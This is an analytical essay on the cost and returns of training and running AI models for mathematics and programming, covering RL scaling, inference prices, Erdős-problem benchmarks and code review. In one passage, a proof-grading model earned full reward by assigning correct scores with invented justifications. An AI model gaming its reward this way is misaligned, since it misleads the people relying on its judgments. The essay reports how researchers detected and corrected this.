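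Weibo's next model, with 3 billion parameters, did even better. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, compared with 94.2 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. In recent programming contests on the website LeetCode, 123 of its 128 submissions passed on the first try, compared with 111 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Few programmers would choose the 3-billion-parameter model over Claude for a large project, so contest results may be a poor guide to wider programming ability. VibeThinker-3B also scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on OJBench, a harder programming benchmark (38.6 against 58.8), and on GPQA (70.2 against 91.9).

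Xu and colleagues think a small model can hold the skill of reasoning but not broad knowledge, because reasoning compresses well and facts don't. The scores fit this idea, but the small model also had a lot of help from stronger models, which wrote several worked solutions to each reasoning problem. The team trained VibeThinker-3B on those solutions before it began learning by trial and error.

Both models therefore show how little it can cost to catch up on contest problems. VibeThinker-1.5B overtook R1 on its chosen contests ten months after R1's release, for a sum that a university department could easily afford. But these results don't show that a small budget could have reached that level first.

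### What more training buys

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much further reinforcement learning improves a model, using two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that training alone would need about 10,000 times as much compute to go from 20% to 80%. A later chart covering both o1 and its successor, o3, supports this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

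Part of the reason is that the model gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining, it can learn something from every word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of thousands of words and receive only a pass or fail result. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

Developers nevertheless got large gains almost for free, because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. Let r be the compute for reinforcement learning divided by the compute for pretraining. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten multiplies total training compute by

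(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

A tenfold increase raises the total by only 9% if r is 0.01, but multiplies it by 1.8 if r is 0.1 and by 5.5 if r is 1. For an early version of R1, r was 0.0375. Judging by a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Ord thinks that model had reached 1 and that the other leading developers were not far behind. If so, the next tenfold increase would cost far more than the last one, for about the same gain.

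Ord's most dramatic claim, that reinforcement learning would need a million times as much compute to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next, is less secure. He combines an estimate that such a jump is worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute with his own finding that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does for the same improvement. If it needed only one and a half times as many, the million would shrink to about 32,000. The charts also come from one company and mostly from one contest. In November, Ord wrote in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 10 or 100 times as much training might bring "another jump or two", whereas he had previously expected at most one.

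Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, argued in January that major gains were coming from this kind of scaling. Their view conflicts with Ord's less than it seems to. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning brought large gains, but he expects the next ones to cost much more. Progress since then doesn't settle whether he is right about that. OpenAI scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath ten months after Ord's second paper, but outsiders can't tell how much post-training compute that took.

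### A ceiling that depends on the model

Public experiments allow a closer look at the returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on training runs and found that their results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and R0 is its starting value. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount of compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A is the highest value R can reach with any amount of compute if the model, data and method stay the same.

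Their best method had a B of about 2, so a developer gets 90% of the possible gain by spending three times M and 99% by spending ten times M. Spending more than that adds almost nothing. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ceiling was 0.61. The curve fitted to the first half of a run lasting 100,000 processor hours predicted the second half well.

A better method or a better model can raise the ceiling. In one test, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 at very little cost. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. But someone first has to pay to pretrain the larger model, so cheap reinforcement learning depends on spending on pretraining.

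Finding a good method was expensive too. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better on small budgets fell behind on large ones, as Ho had reported for pretraining. The 100,000-hour run used at most a quarter of the study's compute. Even at the $2 an hour that Weibo's researchers assumed for an older chip, the whole study would have cost at least $800,000. A leading laboratory could easily afford that, but it is about 100 times VibeThinker-1.5B's reported cost.

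Cheng and colleagues tested the S-shaped curve against a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute. The simpler rule predicted the later results better for a model trained only on mathematics. When they added programming problems, progress leveled off and the S-shaped curve predicted better. Both rules fitted the early data so well that it was hard to tell them apart, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that go far beyond the data. Predictions were also less reliable for programming than for mathematics.

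So the 2026 results don't overturn either Ord or Khatri. Even the more optimistic rule implies diminishing returns, and a doubling of compute is far too small to show whether gains continue over the 100-fold increases Ord considers.

Cheng and colleagues found another limit, which matters for very hard problems. After training, models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, so they had become more consistent but could solve a narrower range of problems. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle where the starting model rarely succeeded, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The researchers also found that about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question, though with so few attempts to compare, some of these approaches may have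 been rare rather than new. A developer hoping for one success on an open problem can't assume that more training on contest problems will make it more likely.

### When no program can mark the answer

Premise 3 holds best for contest mathematics and for short programs with good tests. In research mathematics, a correct final answer isn't enough, because a model can reach it through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to address these problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by training a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language.

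The team first had mathematicians score sample proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, and trained a marking model to predict those scores. But the model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The team therefore had the experts grade the model's explanations too, and trained another model to check whether the errors it reported were real. They used the marking model to train a proof-writing model only after these steps. In the last two rounds of training, models did all the labeling, and their labels agreed well with the experts' judgments in spot checks.

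The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. DeepSeek built it from a version of V3.2, its large general model, so it is not a small model like VibeThinker, although people sometimes mention the two together as specialists in mathematics. Checking also took a lot of computation. For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, which made 4,096 reviews before it revised anything. It still struggled with the most difficult Olympiad problems.

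Lean would make that kind of reviewing unnecessary, but only once someone has stated the theorem correctly in Lean. Hansen's team found a mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code, which shows that this is difficult in practice. Lean also can't establish whether a theorem is worth proving or a new definition is useful. And if every attempt at an open problem fails, the model has nothing to learn from, even with a perfect checker.

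Large software projects have a similar problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some involve better engineering decisions than others. Tests written today can't show whether a design will be easy to change in two years. Developers are building more realistic environments, with the issue trackers and code repositories that programmers use, but they still need a way to grade the model's work.

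Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, considers how to train a model when people can recognize good work afterward but can't write a complete scoring rule in advance. He suggests getting a training signal from records of real work, simulators or judgments made with hindsight. Someone still has to collect the records, build the simulators or decide which judgments to trust. This would bring back much of the human work that automatic checking removed from contest problems, and that work would now require people who can tell good research or engineering from bad.

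## What does it cost to run a model on a hard mathematical problem or a programming task?

Premise 4 is that running a finished model on a task costs less than paying a person to do it. Companies publish what they charge for their models, usually as a price per million tokens, but that price is not enough to work out the cost of a proof or a working program. Models use very different numbers of tokens, many attempts fail, and someone may have to check the result.

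A coding agent rereads the same files and its own earlier work at every step, and providers charge much less for this cached input than for text the model writes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of several coding tasks at Kimi K3's list prices. At low thinking effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while the model's output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

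### How fast are prices falling?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell:

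| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The programming estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval is so wide that the cost could even have risen.

Prices can fall because software improves, because hardware gets cheaper or because competition cuts profit margins. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, because competition between hosting companies keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. For these models, the cost of reaching a given mathematics score fell 4.7-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.3 for better software. By the same reasoning, competition accounts for the remaining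 factor of 2.5 in the 11.7-fold fall for all models. That figure is rough, since the intervals for the two groups overlap. Margins can't shrink forever, so if competition did contribute this much, prices should eventually fall more slowly.

These rates are well below some earlier ones. Epoch AI had found that the price per token of matching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Price per token overstates the saving when newer models write much longer answers, as the first reasoning models did, and understates it when they write shorter ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million eight months later. The total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold a year, even though the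 price per token nearly tripled.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores and found a much slower fall. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The estimate ranged from 29% to 59% depending on how he treated errors in the scale and which benchmarks he trusted. Nearly all of the fall came from companies releasing more capable models at similar prices, rather than cutting the prices of existing ones. There was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

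Zhu's main index covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues track the lowest cost of reaching a given score. This distinction doesn't fully explain the difference in their results, because even the lowest price among Zhu's more capable models fell only 37% to 57% a year. A price per token also doesn't reflect any reduction in the number of tokens a task needs, and the two studies cover different periods.

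The price of a completed task would be more informative, but Zhu couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. His broadest estimate ranges from the price nearly halving each year to more than quadrupling. This is mainly because Artificial Analysis counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to earlier months. He cites a study by Emberson and Roodman, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to confirm or refute it. Reasonable evidence supports a several-fold yearly fall for mathematics up to late 2025. The evidence for programming, and for 2026, is much weaker.

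The cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times what the old one did when it was set.

However, most of the improvement on the mathematics and programming benchmarks would probably have happened without higher spending on inference per task. The best scores on the science questions rose 48% faster before adjusting for cost than after, but the difference was only 14% in mathematics and 12% in programming. Each comparison includes only five record-setting models.

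### What failed attempts add

When attempts can fail, the price of one attempt is not the price of a solution. METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, proposed by Erol and colleagues:

expected cost of a success = cost of one attempt / probability of success

If an attempt costs $100 and one in 20 succeeds, a solution costs $2,000 on average. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that recognizing a success costs nothing. On an open problem, nobody knows that chance in advance, and it may be zero for a given model, in which case no budget is large enough.

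In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. They included a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a central open question in group theory, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments. OpenAI gave a single total cost for the tokens used to solve "these problems", roughly $2,000 at the prices of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

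The wording suggests $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 each. Astra's own prices were about twice Sol's, so the bill at those prices would be closer to $4,000, which is still very cheap. But OpenAI called the ten results a selection, and did not disclose how many other problems the model had tried or what the failures cost. The figure also seems to exclude two later steps, in which people used the model to write up the arguments and the model then translated them into Lean.

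### What two open problems really cost

Epoch AI ran a test that does count the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's many hundreds of problems, chose those he considered most difficult and interesting. A person who solved any one of the 68 could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

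Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help. An attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none.

Including the other 66 attempts, the run cost about $20,000 at $300 per attempt, or $10,000 per solution. The actual cost was higher because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. Epoch AI's software used Sol's prices instead, so failed attempts continued until they had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at Astra's prices, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

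Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. These brought the total to five conjectures solved for more than $220,000. The cost of a solution therefore depends heavily on what one includes:

| Spending included | Total | Solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two successful attempts | $465 | 2 | about $230 |
| The benchmark run, at $300 per attempt | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
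| The benchmark run, at what it really spent | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

Astra produced 14 successful proofs or disproofs of five conjectures, solving some more than once. These cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total spent on all attempts. The cheapest solutions, one for each conjecture, cost about $1,600 in total. A company that disclosed only those five attempts could truthfully say that its model had solved five important open problems for $1,600, even though it had spent about 140 times as much. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the ratio of total spending to the cost of the disclosed solutions was similar for its ten results.

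Larger budgets helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. The first run found three solutions for about $37,000, including the one that went over the limit. The next $180,000 or so found two more, at roughly $90,000 each. Of the 63 conjectures still unsolved, Epoch AI tried 56 between two and five times. Luck also played a part. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it needed three attempts to solve each of two others.

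Adamczewski and Bloom think $10,000 may be a modest price for settling an important open problem. At $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for skilled programmers, $10,000 would buy 67 hours of a person's time, and $44,000 would buy about seven weeks. Erdős posed the oldest of the five problems in 1931, and no mathematician had settled it despite decades of trying. Premise 4 seems to hold for conjectures that Astra can solve. The cost of solving the others is unknown, whether a person or the model does the work.

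On 29 October, the web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) benchmark listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs had settled many of these at once. So the 3% score in September understated what was possible with other methods or budgets. The model may have become more capable since then, or other people may simply have spent more. We can't tell from the list whether solutions have become cheaper, because it leaves out how much the solvers spent on failed attempts.

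### Easier problems and cheaper searches

Other projects have had similar success rates on open problems of very uneven difficulty. Earlier in 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems in a public collection and settled nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously resolved. Some of the other settled statements covered only part of a problem or a weaker version of it.

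According to *OEIS Open* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus keeps a population of incomplete proofs as it searches. Several agents each pick one, change it and check the result in Lean. They can pass any remaining gap to AlphaProof, a separate system that specializes in searching for Lean proofs. The search ends when a proof has no gaps left.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked whether this machinery was worth its cost. They built a much simpler program in which one model edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. When the model gets stuck, it summarizes what it has learned and continues. On five open Erdős problems, a single attempt with this program beat three attempts by the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, at a lower average cost per success. It was also more cost-effective than the full version with the same underlying model.

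The program settled 8 of 236 open targets (3.4%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had settled none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, which shows how much the choice of problems matters. One of the eight results concerned the van der Waerden numbers W(k), which come from a problem about coloring whole numbers. The model proved that W(k)/2^k grows without limit. Solving the related problem in Bloom's benchmark requires proving that the kth root of W(k) grows without limit, a much stronger claim.

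Problems with known solutions are far cheaper to solve. Moalla and colleagues spent an average of $1.08 per problem on 672 problems from past Putnam contests, using an inexpensive open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It solved 598, so each solution cost about $1.21 with the failures included. A Google DeepMind agent had proved 66 of 100 research problems that mathematicians had already solved, with a limit of $100 per problem. The simpler program matched that result with a limit of $25 using Gemini 3.1 Pro and below $9 using GPT-5.6 Sol.

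A spending limit isn't the same as average spending, but these results suggest that costs can fall a lot without a new model. Moalla and colleagues infer that the Google DeepMind agent also ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the reduction from $100 to $25 came from the program around the model. They found that the cost and success rate depended largely on how efficiently the program connected to Lean. On the same budget, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple program but better in theirs. So a proof may be expensive partly because of wasteful software, which anyone can replace.

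### Do coding agents get more expensive as tasks get longer?

In December 2025, Ord argued that people who forecast AI progress were ignoring the cost of longer tasks. METR's time horizon shows that models can complete increasingly long programming tasks with a 50% success rate. Ord asked how the hourly cost of running a model changes as tasks get longer, counting the hours a person would need to do the same work. If running a model costs $20 for a task that takes a programmer two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

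He used a METR chart showing how the length of task each model could manage grew with spending. People cost about $120 an hour whether the task was long or short. The models were much cheaper on tasks well within their ability, but their hourly cost rose steeply near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage. Since o3 failed half of those longer tasks, the cost-of-pass formula gives a cost of $700 per successful hour.

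Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continued, a model might first manage a week-long task at a price nobody would pay, and METR's trend would give too early a date for practical use. He acknowledged that he had data for only some of METR's models, and that the cost estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models might be several times too high.

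Epoch AI replied that such costs fall quickly, by its estimate roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given capability. It imagines an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. At those rates, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

A high price might delay the use of a new capability until the cost falls. At $700 an hour, o3 cost about 5.8 times as much as a person, and at the same rates of decline its cost would take 9 to 13 months to fall to the human level. If a model cost 100 times as much as a person, the wait would be two to three years.

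Epoch AI's reply therefore answers most of Ord's objection about existing capabilities, but not his point about forecasts. A delay of a year or so matters to someone predicting when AI will replace programmers, and that delay would grow if each new capability arrived at a higher multiple of the human cost. The reply also depends on prices continuing to fall quickly, and for programming, Gundlach and colleagues' data can't establish that prices fell at all in 2024 and 2025.

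### The budget at which people become the better buy

In July 2026, METR proposed a more direct comparison, the expenditure horizon, for tasks where the result can always get a little better, such as making a program run faster. An agent often finds the easy improvements cheaply and then gets stuck, while people continue to make progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

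METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. By March 2026, contestants had cut the training time to about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers suggested that another 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then ran six agents at high budgets, spending more than $10,000. Their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. An agent with a $3,000 horizon makes training about 1.2% faster after spending $3,000, the same improvement people would make for that money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains turned out to be random variation when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would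 accept only about 70% of the best agents' changes.

A sensible manager would stop running the agent well before its horizon. Suppose the agent achieves a 1% improvement for $500 and needs another $2,500 to gain a further 0.2%. Its horizon is $3,000, because people would also need $3,000 to reach 1.2%. But people would need $2,500 to reach 1%, so the manager saves the most, $2,000, by stopping the agent at $500, and saves nothing by running it to its horizon.

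The agents' experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because METR gave the agents constant access to expensive chips. If the experiments account for 80% of the cost, making the model's tokens ten times cheaper reduces the total by only 18%. METR thinks a better setup would make the improvements considerably cheaper, but doubts it would change the horizons dramatically or let the agents find larger gains.

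These results come from one contest and from models that companies have since replaced. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and the contest's experiments are unusually quick, which should help agents. METR tested agents working alone, and a person using an agent might well do better than either a person or an agent alone. If a future agent outperforms people at every budget, its expenditure horizon will no longer be finite. In that case, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed result.

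Premise 4 is therefore true of many tasks, but not of everything a model can do. Models are clearly cheaper than people for routine contest mathematics and for programming tasks well within their ability. Near the limit of their ability, they may cost more than a person. An employer can avoid some of this expense by giving each task to whichever is cheaper, as Erol and colleagues' method does, but has to guess in advance which tasks the model will fail.

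### Who checks the proof?

Lean can check a finished formal proof with little computation, but writing one can take much more work than finding the argument. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof was 18 pages long, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), formalizing it later took 1.2 million lines of Lean. The original proof could cite a deep earlier theorem, but nobody had added that theorem to Lean's standard library, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles.

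This is an extreme case. The longest proof that Moalla and colleagues' program completed had 7,124 lines. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems by proving 258 smaller results. A commercial agent had failed on both papers after tens of hours. Formalizing should become cheaper as people add theorems to the shared library, since many later proofs can use each one. Proofs that use unfamiliar mathematics will still be expensive to check this way.

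The cost of formalizing also complicates the comparison between OpenAI's ten results and Epoch AI's benchmark. OpenAI's $2,000 covers finding the arguments, whereas Epoch AI's $300 limit covers finding an argument and writing it in Lean. Astra may have failed some of the benchmark's problems because it had a correct idea but couldn't formalize it within the budget.

As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, someone also has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Moalla and colleagues found several statements in the public collection that did not. Their program even produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved two decades ago, because whoever wrote the Lean version had left out a condition. Lean accepted the disproof because it was valid for the statement as written. Checking statements requires an expert, and Bloom reviewed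 the 18 that AI had written for his benchmark.

Understanding a correct proof takes further time, which none of the dollar figures for these solutions includes. One of Astra's solutions used sequences of matrices to disprove a conjecture about sets of whole numbers. While trying to understand it, Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski write that the effect of such results on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the ideas in them.

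### Who reviews the code?

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. Agents can produce more pull requests than people can review carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the comments.

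Reviewing AI-generated code takes people somewhat more work than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

Less review may not lead to more faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its programmers to double their output. After submitting a pull request written with AI, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may have been busier. After accounting for this, the difference in bug fixes was a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. The researchers call the result suggestive because they couldn't see whether a later fix changed the same files.

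The cost of review limits how much a cheaper model can save. If a reviewer has to check every attempt, the formula for the cost of a success becomes

(cost of running the model + cost of checking) / probability of success

According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra costs about $7 per task at its highest effort setting. Suppose that half of its attempts are acceptable, and that a programmer earning $150 an hour takes 30 minutes to review each one. Each accepted change then costs ($7 + $75) / 0.5, or $164. If the model became ten times cheaper, that would fall only to about $151. If its price stayed the same but 90% of its attempts were acceptable, it would fall to about $91. Automatic tests can reduce the cost of review by rejecting some bad attempts before anyone reads them. But as long as people have to read most of what the model writes, making it more reliable will save more money than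 making it cheaper.

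## Why does spending on the next generation keep rising?

When software improves several-fold a year, a developer can match its last model for a fraction of what that model cost. But the leading developers have kept raising their spending. Amodei (2025) gave the clearest explanation in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that January, just after DeepSeek's R1 had driven down the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia.

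### How a saving can raise the bill

In an example from Amodei, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If better software halves the compute needed, a company can reach 60% for $50 million, or keep spending $100 million and reach about 66%, because each doubling of effective compute adds about 6 points. Amodei expects companies to put the saving into a better model, and usually to raise their budgets as well, because a smarter model is so valuable to them.

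A little algebra shows when that would make sense. Suppose that a model is worth w(AS)^s dollars to its developer, where S is spending on compute, A is the efficiency of the software, and w and s are positive constants, with s below 1. To make w(AS)^s - S as large as possible, the developer should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value:

swA^s S^(s - 1) = 1

Solving for S gives

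S = constant × A^(s/(1 - s))

The best budget therefore rises as software improves. A tenfold gain in efficiency makes it worth spending ten times as much if s is 0.5, but only about 1.8 times as much if s is 0.2. If s were above 1, returns would never diminish, and the developer should spend whatever it could raise.

Under other assumptions, efficiency gains don't raise spending. A developer that wants only a fixed capability can spend a tenth as much after a tenfold efficiency gain. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same dollar value, the best budget doesn't depend on efficiency. Nobody seems to have measured which case applies to AI. Altman's claim that value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence would justify heavy reinvestment if true, but he and Amodei run companies that raise money on that expectation.

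### Did developers reinvest?

Anthropic's accounts fit Amodei's argument well. The company published them in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses them to estimate how the company divided its compute:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
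| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Compute for training, research and internal use grew about twice as fast as the cost of serving customers. Some of it went to employees using Claude for their own work, so it didn't all go into better models.

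Customers also responded to lower prices by buying more. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, yet revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

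None of this proves that efficiency caused the extra spending, because competition could have the same effect. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to the filing. A company in that position may have to keep developing new models just to retain its customers. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the newsletter OnlyCFO, points out that Anthropic's profit margins look better than they are because they leave out this development spending. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only about 55 cents if half of its research and development counts as a cost of earning that revenue. The newsletter chose half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is.

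Amodei also wrote in his essay that R1 had arrived at a temporary "crossover point" when several companies could build good reasoning models, and he predicted that this would quickly end as everyone spent more (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). His prediction has come only partly true. OpenAI and Anthropic still make the best models overall, but followers such as Moonshot have stayed within months of them.

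### How much does the next improvement cost?

The scaling law gives a rough idea of why the leaders might need larger budgets even with better software. DeepMind's Chinchilla study published separate exponents for the size of the model (0.34) and the amount of training text (0.28). When a developer increases both in the best proportion, the exponent for compute, a, follows from

1/a = 1/0.34 + 1/0.28

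which makes a about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss, the part of the error that more compute can remove, then takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 91 times as much compute. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to much smaller Transformers, it takes about 1,700 times as much.

Now suppose that a developer has just finished a $1 billion training run and wants to halve the remaining error within two years. The table shows the cost of the new run at constant prices for compute:

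| Exponent | With today's software | If software improves threefold a year | If software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | $91 billion | $10 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 0.093 | $1.7 trillion | $190 billion | $17 billion |

Software progress offsets most of the increase in every case, but the new run costs less than the old one only in the most favorable case. If cheaper hardware also cut the price of computation 1.4-fold a year, all the figures that assume a two-year wait would roughly halve.

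The threefold column is probably closer to a leader's situation, because the higher estimates of software progress include followers that learned from stronger models. A leader that refused to raise its budget could still halve the error by waiting for

ln 2 / (a ln r)

years, where r is the yearly improvement in software. At threefold a year, that comes to 4.1 years with the larger exponent and 6.8 with the smaller one, or longer if the frozen budget slowed software progress.

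### Why loss is a poor guide to the value of a proof

Halving a model's prediction error can more than double the number of proofs it completes. Suppose that a proof has 200 steps and that a single mistake ruins it. A model with a 2% chance of error at each step completes 1.8% of such proofs. Halving the error rate raises this to 13%, a second halving to 37% and a third to 61%. If each halving took the same multiple of compute, the first would be by far the most worthwhile, since it multiplies the number of finished proofs by more than seven. Real models can do better because they correct mistakes, especially when the proof checker Lean identifies where a proof has failed.

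Loss also averages over all kinds of text. A model can lower its loss by predicting sports reports more accurately, without getting any better at mathematics. The value of a proof also depends on what people already know. The first proof of a famous conjecture may be worth a great deal and the second very little, even if both took the same skill. A program's value depends on how many people need it.

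GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows that a larger model is not always more useful. It was OpenAI's big attempt to improve a model through more pretraining. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. He is inferring OpenAI's opinion from outside the company, but its next flagship did take a different approach.

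### What a developer pays for

People who discuss the cost of a model often mean only the final training run. DeepSeek's figure of $5.58 million, for example, covers only that run, and analysts at Bank of America called it misleading for that reason.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, in addition to $1.8 billion on inference. According to documents OpenAI had shown to investors, it spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute that year.

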